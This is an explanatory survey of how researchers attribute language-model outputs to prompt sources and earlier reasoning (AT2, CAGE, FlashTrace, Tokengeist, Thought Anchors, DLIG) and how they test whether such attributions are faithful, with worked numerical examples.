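An attention weight shows how strongly the model draws on one position while processing another, so researchers began displaying these weights as explanations soon after attention came into use. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that the weights often disagreed with gradients and could be changed considerably without much effect on the output. Serrano and Smith found that a weight helped predict the effect of setting it to zero, but that gradients predicted this better. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace that whether attention weights explain an output depends on what one expects of an explanation.

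The main objection to using attention weights to explain transformers is that attention is only part of the calculation. A word with an attention weight of 0.6 contributes nothing if the vector it multiplies is zero. Achtibat and colleagues add that a model stores much of its factual knowledge in feed-forward layers, outside attention, and that attention weights do not depend on which output the analyst wants to explain. Attention rollout multiplies the weights of successive layers to trace longer paths, but it still leaves out the model's other components.

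### Learning which attention heads to trust

Each layer of a transformer has many attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights and can serve different purposes. Averaging them mixes informative heads with uninformative ones. With AT2, Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead learn a coefficient for each head from the results of ablations. The score of source i is

Aᵢ = Σₕ θₕ aᵢₕ

where aᵢₕ is the attention that head h pays to the source, averaged over the tokens of the response, and θₕ is the head's coefficient. The next table applies this to the Cassini prompt with two invented heads, the first with a coefficient of 2 and the second with 0.

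| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from the first head | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Attention from the second head | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Plain average | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| AT2 score | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The plain average puts the irrelevant sentence C first, while the learned coefficients restore the right order.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 on 2,000 examples, running 32 random ablations of each and blocking attention to about half of the sources every time. They adjusted the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining sources correlated as closely as possible with the logit of the response's probability. The same coefficients work for any later prompt to that model.

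AT2 was tested on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with four datasets of questions and summaries, and on a reasoning model whose answers were attributed to its own written thoughts. It always did better than averaged attention and gradient size. It was about as accurate as linear surrogates fitted separately to each example with many ablations, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions did about as well as those learned from the task itself. The comparison used a basic gradient method, so it does not show how AT2 compares with DeltaTrace or AttnLRP.

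Once trained, AT2 takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. A surrogate with 32 ablations takes at least 64 times as long. Training AT2 takes about as much computation as 64,000 forward passes, so its total computation falls below that of the 32-ablation surrogate after roughly 2,000 responses, or below that of a 256-ablation surrogate after about 250. Direct ablation takes less computation for someone who wants to explain a handful of responses.

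AT2 is fast because it predicts the effects of ablations without performing any on the prompt being explained. Unlike ESCI, it uses the model's internal activity for that prompt, but an attention head can attend to a sentence that has no effect on the answer. The training objective rewards only correlation, which stays the same if all the scores double, so the scores are not in nats and do not add up to a measured difference. Because the training ablations remove half of the sources at a time, the scores have the same weakness as linear surrogates when many sources repeat the same fact.

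The scores are still accurate enough to help shorten prompts. On 4,000 HotpotQA questions, where most of the supplied passages are distractions, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the passages with the highest AT2 scores and had the model answer again. The answers improved more than when a surrogate with 32 ablations chose the passages.

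## How is credit traced through text the model wrote itself?

When a reasoning model generates its final answer, much of its input is text it generated earlier. An attribution map for the answer may therefore highlight mostly the model's own words, which can lead readers to commit the self-attribution fallacy, the mistake of concluding that the prompt did not matter.

Nguyen gives the example of a model that summarises a document and adds a "fact" the document does not contain. If an analyst attributes the false word to both the document and the summary so far, most of the credit goes to the words just before it. This map shows only which words helped to predict the false one, so it does not establish that the model made up the fact without help from the document. To find out whether a passage in the document misled the model, the analyst has to hold the summary so far fixed and give credit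 only to the document. The two maps also suggest different repairs, since the first points to how the model generates text and the second to a passage in the source.

In Nguyen's tests of OLMoE-1B-7B, the generated prefix received on average 29% of the credit by absolute value, and the question received 25%. Nguyen then held the prefix fixed so that only the prompt could receive credit. The new ranking of prompt tokens had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and about two of the top five tokens changed (56% overlap).

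Holding the generated prefix fixed leaves out the input's indirect influence through words the model has already written. For example, a passage in a source document may lead the model to write a particular word early in a summary, and that word may then lead it to write a false one later.

### Adding up the paths

CAGE, the method in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, traces credit through text the model generated. It uses an existing attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence, including those in the prompt. For each generated sentence, it then sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so that the shares of credit add up to 1.

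In an invented example, the prompt contains sentence A, "Tickets cost £4 each", and sentence B, "Ana buys three and pays with a £20 note". The model writes a working step, "The tickets cost £12", and then an answer, "Ana gets £8 change". These three sentences feed into the answer with the following direct shares:

| Sentence explained | A | B | Working step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working step | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
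| Answer | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

Looking only at direct influence on the answer, B seems three times as important as A. CAGE adds the route through the working step by multiplying the shares along it:

- A: 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.53
- B: 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.47

The price now ranks slightly above the purchase, and the two scores add up to 1. For longer reasoning, let D be the matrix of direct shares. The total influence is

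D(I − D)⁻¹ = D + D² + D³ + …

where I is the identity matrix. D² covers paths with one sentence in between, D³ covers paths with two, and so on. The series ends because no sentence can influence an earlier one. The paper also prints a formula for one sentence at a time, but read literally it stops at paths with one sentence in between, so the matrix version is safer.

CAGE's assumptions limit what these numbers mean. A prompt sentence that made the answer less likely gets no negative credit. Because the shares always add up to 1, they don't show how much the prompt changed the answer's probability. Multiplying along a path also assumes that anything that influenced a step influenced the later text that used it. If the working step had also mentioned the concert's date, copied from a third prompt sentence, that sentence would receive part of the 0.80, although the answer depends only on the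 price.

The paper tested CAGE with five attribution methods, comparing each with a version that adds up only direct influence from the prompt. The tests masked whole prompt sentences in order of credit, using RISE and a related measure. CAGE scored better in all 40 comparisons across MoreHopQA, whose questions require several facts, and a task of listing facts from the prompt. These comparisons used two 8-billion-parameter models, and the average gain was 11%. CAGE also scored better in all 40 comparisons on mathematics problems, with an average gain of 16%.

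CAGE's improvements are consistent but vary in size. With Qwen 3 8B on MoreHopQA, CAGE lowered the RISE score (lower is better) for masking single sentences from 0.305 to 0.230. For another method on the fact-listing task, it lowered the score only from 0.185 to 0.184. The abstract's average gain of "up to 40%" comes from a different test, which measures whether a method spreads credit evenly over the sentences needed to solve a mathematics problem.

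### Following long reasoning with FlashTrace

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before answering, which makes the prompt's contribution harder to see in an attribution map. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B retrieve several items from a long text, with and without reasoning first. It answered correctly both ways. When they attributed the answers with AttnLRP, the reasoning received about 80% of the credit, and over 90% as it grew longer.

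They then ranked the prompt tokens alone and measured what share of the tokens needed for the answer were in the top 10%. The share was 26% for direct answers but under 10% when the model reasoned first. So the reasoning took credit from the prompt and also made the ranking of the prompt tokens worse.

Their method, FlashTrace, passes credit back in hops:

1. Attribute the answer to the prompt and the reasoning.
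2. Make the reasoning the new target, weighting each of its tokens by the credit it received.
3. Attribute this target to the text before it.
4. Multiply the prompt's new credit by the share that the reasoning held, and add it to the prompt's original credit.

Suppose 10% of the answer's credit goes to the prompt and 90% to the reasoning, and the second hop passes 40% of the reasoning's credit back to the prompt. The prompt's total is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.46. The remaining 0.54 stays on the reasoning unless the analyst adds more hops.

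A token's vector inside the model is a sum of contributions from other tokens. At each hop, FlashTrace scores a contribution by how much the vector would shrink without it, where a vector's size is the sum of its entries' absolute values. For example, the vector (3, −1) has size 4. Removing a contribution of (2, 0) leaves (1, −1), which has size 2, so the contribution scores 2. Removing (−1, 0) would make the vector larger, so that contribution scores zero. Like CAGE, FlashTrace therefore discards opposing influences. Pan and colleagues say the score measures how much information passes into the target, not causal effect.

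FlashTrace is fast because it treats many target tokens as one. An attention head sends the same vector from a source to every later token, multiplied by that token's attention weight. If two target tokens attend to a source with weights of 0.3 and 0.1, the source's combined contribution is 0.4 times that vector, so one calculation covers both. For a target of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, compared with over 38 minutes for the fastest older method.

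FlashTrace helped most when the answer depended on a chain of steps. In tasks where one variable takes its value from another, which takes its value from a third, FlashTrace ranked 51% to 76% of the needed tokens in the top 10%, compared with 17% to 25% for the best older method on each task. On six simpler retrieval tasks, it was sometimes better and sometimes slightly worse than Information Flow Routes, an older method that uses the same kind of score but has no second hop.

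All the experiments used one recursive hop, and *Tracing the Evidence* criticises this limit because evidence can pass through many generated tokens before it reaches the answer. Pan and colleagues compared FlashTrace with an exhaustive calculation over individual reasoning tokens on MoreHopQA. The exhaustive version had a RISE score of 0.116 and took 11.2 seconds, while FlashTrace scored 0.128 and took 0.72 seconds. FlashTrace was about fifteen times faster, but its score was about 10% worse, although Pan and colleagues call the results a match.

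In DeltaTrace, Liang and colleagues avoid hops by scoring the reasoning and the answer together as one fixed response. A prompt word therefore gets credit for every part of the reasoning that it made more likely. The scores explain the response as a whole, but they are less suited to explaining the answer alone, because they include the prompt's effect on digressions that didn't affect the answer.

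### Tracing a claim across a conversation

An AI agent that looks up records and talks to a customer produces a similar chain over many turns. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer in turn 28 that travel insurance will provide a full refund. The claim depends on the agent's decision in turn 24 that the customer was eligible. That decision combined the customer's health reason from turn 23 with an insurance record from turn 9, which the agent had found using the user ID given in turn 3.

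Attributing the claim to the whole conversation at once ranked turn 27 first, even though that turn only confirms the cancellation and contains nothing about insurance. Tang and colleagues use "provenance collapse" to mean that an original source gets little credit because a later turn has already incorporated its content.

Tokengeist starts with a claim in one of the agent's messages and uses an ordinary attribution method to choose up to three earlier turns. It stops at anything the user wrote. From a tool's output, it goes to the turn where the agent called the tool. If it reaches another of the agent's messages, it attributes that message to earlier turns, continuing for up to eight levels. Finally, it removes links much weaker than the strongest one from the same turn.

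Tang and colleagues tested this on claims from customer-service and other tool-using conversations. On TauBench, which covers airlines and shops, attributing everything at once with averaged attention or AT2 found 18% of the original sources on average, while Tokengeist found 87%. The rule for tool outputs added at most 4 percentage points by itself, so it explains little of this improvement.

The result shows that repeated tracing can reconstruct where information came from, but it is weaker evidence of what the model used. When Tang and colleagues replaced attention with a simple comparison of meanings, which uses nothing from inside the model, Tokengeist still found 76.5% of the sources on TauBench. It was much worse at identifying the links between turns. Language models produced the reference answers, and people reviewed a sample but did not write any full graph from scratch. In the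 main TauBench test, GPT-4.1 wrote the agent's messages, while smaller open models supplied the attention weights. When the attributing model had written the messages itself, repeated tracing again did much better, but this test included only claims whose whole chain of sources survived when the model rewrote the conversation.

### Letting the model continue differently

All of these methods keep the recorded text, but an analyst can also have the model regenerate the text after a change. If the analyst deletes "The tickets cost £12" and rescores "Ana gets £8 change", the answer may become much less likely. The size of the drop shows how much the recorded answer relied on the recorded step. If the model instead continues freely from the point of deletion, it may work out the £12 again and reach the same answer. Regeneration therefore shows whether the model needed to write that step at that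 point.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used regeneration to find which sentences steer a model's reasoning. They chose ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 solved 25% to 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, and the 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences.

For every sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote something else in its place. They discarded the cases where the new sentence meant much the same as the old one. A sentence's importance was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the final answers without it and with it. For example, if 80% of continuations reach 19 with the sentence and 30% without it, and all the others reach 20, the importance is

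0.3 × log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.2) = 0.58 nats

The replacements are sentences that the model itself would write at that point, so this method avoids the strange inputs that deletion can create.

Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back over earlier work influenced the answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. When Bogdan and colleagues instead interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, calculations seemed most important. A calculation changes the answer the model can give at that point, but the model may have been almost certain to do that calculation once it had written the plan.

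One problem was to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The model first answered 20, since each of the five digits corresponds to four binary digits. The correct answer is 19 because the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero. In sentence 13, the model wrote that it would convert the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations reaching 19 rose sharply. Making the model answer immediately after this sentence did not reveal its importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

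They also measured more direct effects by blocking attention to one sentence and recording how the predictions for each later sentence changed. The results had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those from regeneration, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some difference is expected because regeneration includes indirect effects, but random variation and the unfamiliar inputs created by blocking attention may also contribute. The main results come from only 20 solutions by one model, so the ranking of sentence types may not hold for other tasks.

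Regeneration can also underrate an idea that the model repeats. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that reasoning models often write a removed idea again later. It therefore defines a stricter measure of how much the idea matters, which compares the answers when the idea is absent from all of the reasoning. The original measure shows how much depends on stating the idea in one particular sentence.

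### Replaying the same random choices

Running the model again also changes its random choices, so a new continuation will usually differ from the old one even without an edit. Bogdan and colleagues average over 100 continuations, which shows how an edit changes the model's tendencies but not what would have happened in a particular case.

In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) generate counterfactual text by reusing the random numbers from the original run. Their sampler draws a random number from a Gumbel distribution for each possible token, adds it to the token's log-probability, and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it.

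Suppose "sea" has a probability of 0.6 and "sky" 0.4, and their random numbers are 0.2 and 0.5. Adding each random number to the natural log of its token's probability gives −0.31 for "sea" and −0.42 for "sky", so the model writes "sea", which has the higher total. If an edit earlier in the text changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the same random numbers still give "sea". If the edit makes both probabilities 0.5, the totals become −0.49 and −0.19, and the model writes "sky". The sampler switches to another token only if that token has become more likely relative to the original one.

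In one test, Llama 3 wrote a story about a captain called Lyra who finds a golden island but loses everyone she loves. Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve and had the model regenerate the rest. With new random numbers, the story diverged from the original after a few words. With the original numbers, the next sentence stayed the same, but Maeve was eventually reunited with a lost love. This doesn't show that the name Maeve leads to happy endings, because each random number belongs to a position in the text. Once one version is a word longer than the other, the same numbers apply to different words, and a small difference can grow for arbitrary reasons.

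Results like this also depend on how the sampler uses its random numbers, which the model's outputs cannot reveal. For example, suppose an edit changes the probabilities of three colours:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| After the edit | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Suppose the original text has "blue", and an edit changes the probabilities of "red", "blue" and "green" from 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. A common way to sample is to give each colour a section of the line from 0 to 1, with length equal to its probability, and pick a random point. If the order is red, blue, green, "blue" covers 0.3 to 0.7 before the edit and 0.5 to 0.9 afterwards, so a point that gave "blue" now gives "red" half the time. If the order is red, green, blue, "blue" covers 0.6 to 1 before and after the edit, so it never changes. With the Gumbel sampler, "blue" becomes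 "red" one time in six.

All three samplers produce each colour equally often, both before and after the edit, so no amount of generated text could show which one is right. Someone who built the sampler knows how it works, but the result still depends on both the sampler and the model. The Gumbel rule tends to keep the original wording, which is useful for comparing texts, but Chatzi and colleagues cite Haugh and Singal's argument that whether this property is appropriate depends on the application.

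The assumption also affects what the method can show about bias. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 invent 114 people, then changed each person's sex while reusing the random numbers. Most of the men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most of the women the same or a higher income if they had been men, although the median income was originally equal for both sexes. A different sampler could change how many individuals gain or lose, but not the expected income after the edit, so an average effect over many runs is stronger evidence of bias than any individual case.

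### Diffusion models: when does the prompt matter?

A masked diffusion language model has no left-to-right prefix, but each denoising step takes the model's own half-finished text from the previous step as input. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* introduces Diffusion Layer Integrated Gradients (DLIG), which attributes the response at any chosen step.

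DLIG records the vectors at one layer with the prompt present and again with it masked, then applies Integrated Gradients along the line between the two sets. The target is usually the words filled in so far, but it can be a fixed text. Repeating this for many layers and steps shows when and where each part of the prompt has an effect.

For each layer and step, the attributions over all positions should add up to the change in score caused by masking the prompt. But here too, some of the prompt's credit can go to positions in the generated response, because their vectors already contain information from the prompt that was added at earlier layers.

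The paper tested DLIG on DiffuGPT-M, a model with 355 million parameters, using 64 denoising steps. In one task, the model had to follow a chain of facts, mixed with irrelevant ones, to choose between two answers. When the model was right, the share of positive credit on the facts in the correct chain was 15 percentage points higher than an even spread would give. This concentration was strongest in the early denoising steps and in the middle to upper layers. The difference was almost as large, at 14 points, when the model chose the wrong answer, so a focus on irrelevant facts does not explain the errors.

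This is the paper's clearest evidence that prompt tokens can take effect early, because it uses fixed target sentences that have a score at every step. If the target is whatever the model has filled in so far, there may be nothing to score at first. In a yes-or-no task, 93% of examples had no attribution at the first step.

The same problem affects a test in which the model filled in the missing third sentence of five-sentence stories. The average credit for the surrounding sentences, ignoring signs, fell from 102 at the first step to about 59 at step 45, then rose to 64 near the end. The paper emphasises the late rise, but the earlier fall is much larger. That fall is hard to interpret because only 124 of the 1,000 stories had any words to score at the first step. The sentences before the gap received slightly more credit than those after it, which an ordinary left-to-right model could not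 have used.

The numerical accuracy of DLIG's scores is also uncertain. The main analyses averaged the gradient at only 12 points along each line, but the check that the scores add up correctly used 200 to 1,000. Nguyen applied ordinary Integrated Gradients to a larger diffusion model, Steerling-8B, and found that the error fell from 88% with 8 points to 18% with 256. The two methods integrate over different vectors, so DLIG's error may be smaller, but a check at 12 points would be more reassuring.

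DLIG holds the half-finished text fixed at each step, so its score for a late step leaves out the prompt's earlier influence on that text. To measure the prompt's full effect on the final text, an analyst would have to change the prompt and rerun all the denoising steps.

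## How can we tell whether an attribution is faithful?

Attribution methods often rank the same words differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement is because the methods measure different things, but some must be error.

An attribution is faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model behaves. Nobody knows the correct scores for a large model, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly, usually by removing the parts that a method scored highly and measuring how the output changes. The result depends on how they remove these parts, how much they remove, and what they compare the change with.

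### Faithful or merely convincing

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In its example, a judge sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A convincing explanation that misdescribes the model may be the worst outcome, because the judge will rely on it.

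They argue that faithfulness tests should not use people's opinions of an explanation, because people could judge its faithfulness only if they already understood the model, in which case they would not need the explanation. They also reject using evidence marked by people as an answer key. Such evidence shows which words should have mattered, but a model can rely on other words, especially when it is wrong.

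An explanation can help people make better decisions and still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make fewer mistakes by trusting the answers with better-looking highlights, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, shows that methods can rank differently on the two standards. On film reviews, attention weights agreed with the marked words better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect). But removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the classifier's probability by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for attention.

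Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness rest on three assumptions, which they do not necessarily endorse:

- **Same decisions, same reasoning:** two models that always give the same output should get the same explanation.
- **Similar inputs, similar reasoning:** an explanation should change little if the input and output change little.
- **Independent contributions:** some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes separately.

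Frye and colleagues relied on something like the first assumption to argue for conditioning, but Janzing and colleagues would reject that assumption. The Cassini sentences violate the third assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail some test on some input, so they recommend measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs.

### Removing the highest-scoring parts

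DeYoung and colleagues use two measures. If r is the set of highest-scoring parts and m is the model's probability for its original answer, then

comprehensiveness = m(full input) − m(input without r)

sufficiency = m(full input) − m(r alone)

A good attribution has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. If r contains only Cassini sentence A, comprehensiveness is 0.82 − 0.45 = 0.37 and sufficiency is 0.82 − 0.61 = 0.21. If r contains both A and B, comprehensiveness is 0.81 and sufficiency is 0.08.

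The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) avoids choosing one size for r. It removes the sources in order of their scores and averages the fall over all N steps:

AOPC = (1/N) Σᵢ [f(full input) − f(input without the top i sources)]

Removing A, then B, then C lowers the Cassini score by a cumulative 0.6, 4.4 and 4.8 nats. The AOPC is the average of these three drops, 3.27 nats.

Researchers use the name AOPC for several calculations, so figures from different studies are rarely comparable. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) uses every step, as in this formula. DeYoung and colleagues remove up to 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Liu and colleagues stop at 20% and reverse the sign, so a more negative AOPC is better.

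RISE, the masking test that Liang and colleagues used for DeltaTrace, is named after a 2018 method for explaining image classifiers. It uses a deletion curve, made by masking the prompt's tokens from the highest score down. An insertion curve is made by starting with a blank prompt and restoring the tokens in the same order. At each step, *Tracing the Evidence* rescores the fixed response by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, exp[(1/n) Σ log p(yₜ)], where n is the number of response tokens. This keeps the score between 0 and 1 for a response of any length. The result is the area under the curve, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

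| Order of the Cassini sentences | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| A, C, B | 0.41 | 0.56 |

Suppose sentences A and B state the same fact and sentence C is irrelevant. Ranking them A, C, B instead of A, B, C makes the deletion result much worse, because B still supports the output after A and C are removed. It barely affects insertion, because B adds little once A is present. Methods that find every copy of a fact, such as Shapley values, therefore score better on deletion and comprehensiveness, while methods that quickly find one complete set of evidence score better on insertion and sufficiency.

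These measures use only the order of the scores, so the leave-one-out scores (0.6, 0.2 and 0.1) and the Shapley values (2.5, 2.1 and 0.2) get identical results, although their values for B differ by a factor of ten. Magnitude-aligned scoring (MAS), which *FRInGe* (2026) describes for image classifiers, also uses the sizes of the scores. At each step, it compares the remaining share of the model's score with the remaining share of the total attribution, and penalises any mismatch. In this example, removing A leaves 88% of the 4.8-nat gain, but only 33% of the leave-one-out total and 48% of the Shapley total.

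Checking the sizes of attribution scores as well as their order can change how large an improvement looks. In one of the mathematics tests in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, CAGE lowered the RISE score of Integrated Gradients from 0.429 to 0.412 and its MAS score from 0.603 to 0.508. Lower is better for both, so CAGE seems to have improved the sizes of the attribution scores more than their order.

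### Predicting the effect of an ablation

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two further measures for ContextCite. One is the top-k log-probability drop, which is how much the response's log-probability falls when the k highest-scoring sources are removed. For the Cassini ranking, the drop is 0.6 nats for k = 1 and 4.4 nats for k = 2. The measure favours leave-one-out at k = 1, but not at larger k.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests predictions about many ablations. For each of several random ablations, it adds up the attributions of the sources that remain. It is the Spearman correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response:

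LDS = Spearman(sums of remaining attributions, actual probabilities)

Over the eight subsets of Cassini sentences, the leave-one-out scores and the Shapley values both have a perfect LDS of 1. Yet leave-one-out greatly underestimates the joint effect of A and B, and the Shapley values overestimate the effect of removing A alone. A high LDS means that an attribution ranks ablations correctly, even if its estimates of their effects are far off. The measure favours ContextCite and similar surrogates, which are trained on the same kind of random ablation.

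Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, does measure errors in size. Adapted to ablations, it is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual falls, where R is the set of sources removed and Aᵢ is the attribution of source i:

infidelity = average over R of [Σᵢ∈R Aᵢ − (v(all) − v(all except R))]²

| Sets of Cassini sentences removed | Leave-one-out | Shapley values |
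|---|---|---|
| One sentence at a time | 0 | 2.4 |
| Every possible set, equally often | 4.0 | 2.1 |

Lower is better, so which method does best depends on the choice of ablations. No three scores could reduce the second row to zero, because the effects of A and B overlap. Edin and colleagues give a simpler example, a function that returns 1 if at least one of two inputs is present. Removing either input alone changes nothing, so each should get 0, but removing both lowers the output by 1, so their scores should add up to 1. Any claim of faithfulness should therefore specify the ablations, as Madsen and colleagues' definition requires.

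### When the test and the method use the same replacement

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) showed in *Double Trouble* how much a test's choice of replacement can matter. They studied input marginalisation, which averages over replacement words from BERT. Kim and colleagues had used it to explain text classifiers and found it better than leave-one-out that replaces the word with an unknown token or zeros. Pham and colleagues added to the comparison the simplest version of leave-one-out, which deletes the word.

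Both methods were tested on BERT classifiers for film reviews (SST-2) and for pairs of sentences that may contradict each other (e-SNLI). Each test removed the highest-scoring words one at a time, up to 20% of the text, and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's probability, where a lower area is better. One version deleted the words, and the other replaced each with BERT's top suggestion.

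| Dataset | What the test does to a word | Input marginalisation | Leave-one-out by deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | deletes it | 0.4732 | 0.4241 |
| SST-2 | replaces it using BERT | 0.4922 | 0.5065 |
| e-SNLI | deletes it | 0.3912 | 0.2506 |
| e-SNLI | replaces it using BERT | 0.2816 | 0.3328 |

Each method scores best when the test handles words the same way the method does. Kim and colleagues used only the BERT version of the test, so their result could not show that input marginalisation was more faithful in general. Repeating the SST-2 comparison with RoBERTa's suggestions gave the same pattern.

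Pham and colleagues then tried three tests that avoid this bias, and none showed an overall advantage for input marginalisation:

- **Retraining:** They removed the top 10%, 20% or 30% of words from every SST-2 example and trained five new classifiers on the shortened texts. A larger fall in accuracy suggests that the removed words were more important. With 10% of words deleted, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% for leave-one-out and 76.2% for input marginalisation, compared with 89.2% for random words. This was the only significant difference between the two methods, whether the words were deleted or replaced using BERT.
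- **Human highlights:** Leave-one-out agreed better overall with words that people had marked. On an F1 scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.53 against 0.52 for film reviews and 0.23 against 0.09 for MultiRC, a dataset of questions about longer passages.
- **Randomised weights:** They gave the classifiers' last layer random weights, which should change any attribution that depends on the classifier. On SST-2, the scores changed sign for 71% of words with leave-one-out and 62% with input marginalisation.

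These tests also have weaknesses. Retraining makes the shortened texts familiar to the classifier, but the new classifier may learn to use clues that the original ignored. Retraining therefore gives better evidence about which words carry information than about which words the original classifier used. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, comparing an attribution with human highlights measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness.

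Randomising the weights also shows that averaging over substitutes gives predictable words low scores. In a sentence about hot air balloons, the scores for "hot" and "air" stayed near zero whatever the weights were, because BERT could predict both words from the surrounding ones.

Pham and colleagues also found that deleting a single word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, so leave-one-out had little to gain from more natural text. LIME deletes about half the words at a time, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. Replacing the deleted words with BERT's predictions slightly but consistently improved LIME's retraining results, though not its agreement with human highlights. Natural replacements therefore seem more useful for methods that remove a lot of text. This evidence all comes from classifiers, but the bias results from the test's design and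 could also affect studies of generated text.

Ablated text also makes some tests easy to game. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks (2023)* added a procedure that lets a classifier detect ablated text and respond to it differently. On a dataset of medical trials, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention weights from 0.13 to 0.61 and that of random attribution scores from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 score stayed at 58.2. High comprehensiveness can therefore reflect how a model handles ablated text, even if the attribution contains no information.

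### Correcting for differences between models

Edin and colleagues show that even perfect attributions can have different AOPC values on different models. Suppose two models each compute a weighted sum of four yes-or-no inputs. The first uses weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second uses 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. When every input is "yes", both models return 1, and the weights are the correct attributions. Removing the inputs in order of weight, largest first, gives an AOPC of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second depends mostly on one input.

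Their repair, Normalized AOPC, places the result between the worst and best values that any order of removal could give:

Normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Both models then score 1. For the Cassini prompt, the lowest possible AOPC is 1.73 and the highest is 3.27. The order B, A, C has an AOPC of 3.13, which normalises to 0.91.

Finding the exact limits requires testing every order, so for longer texts Edin and colleagues use a search that keeps only the most promising orders at each step. They tested twelve classifiers and eight attribution methods. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for a BERT classifier, so a score of 0.25 would be good for the RoBERTa classifier but poor for the BERT one.

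Normalising often changed which models seemed to have the most faithful explanations. On longer texts, the rank correlation between the model rankings before and after normalising ranged from 0.25 to 1. Normalising hardly changed the ranking of attribution methods within a model, where the correlations were 0.81 to 0.99. The correction therefore matters most for claims that one model is easier to explain than another. It does not solve the replacement problem, because the limits used for normalising are computed from the same kind of masked text as the AOPC itself.

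### Correcting for how much text remains

The two measures that Zhao and Shan used for ReAGent, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, treat each attribution as a probability between 0 and 1. Soft-NS keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, while Soft-NC removes it with that probability. Removing a token means setting its embedding to zero. Both measures compare the model's next-token predictions before and after, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If D₀ is the distance after removing everything, then

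Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − distance after keeping high-scoring tokens) / D₀

Soft-NC = distance after removing high-scoring tokens / D₀

A higher Soft-NS is better. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method with larger attribution scores keeps more text in the Soft-NS test, which makes the original prediction easier to preserve. On IMDb film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while Integrated Gradients kept 18 and the value zeroing method kept 8. The random scores had a Soft-NS of 0.132, better than six of the seven real methods.

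Huang and Chan's versions, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, raise all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that the new scores average a target π. For example, scores of 0.64, 0.36 and 0.04 would keep 1.04 tokens on average. Their square roots, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, average 0.53 and would keep 1.6 tokens. The tokens keep the same ranking, and every method with the same π keeps (or removes) the same expected number of tokens. Huang and Chan vary π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

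After this correction, random scores had the lowest average π-Soft-NS on both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. But random scores still did better on π-Soft-NC than three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. This may be because some attribution methods are poor at finding the tokens whose removal matters, or because zeroing embeddings disrupts the model so much that the choice of tokens makes little difference.

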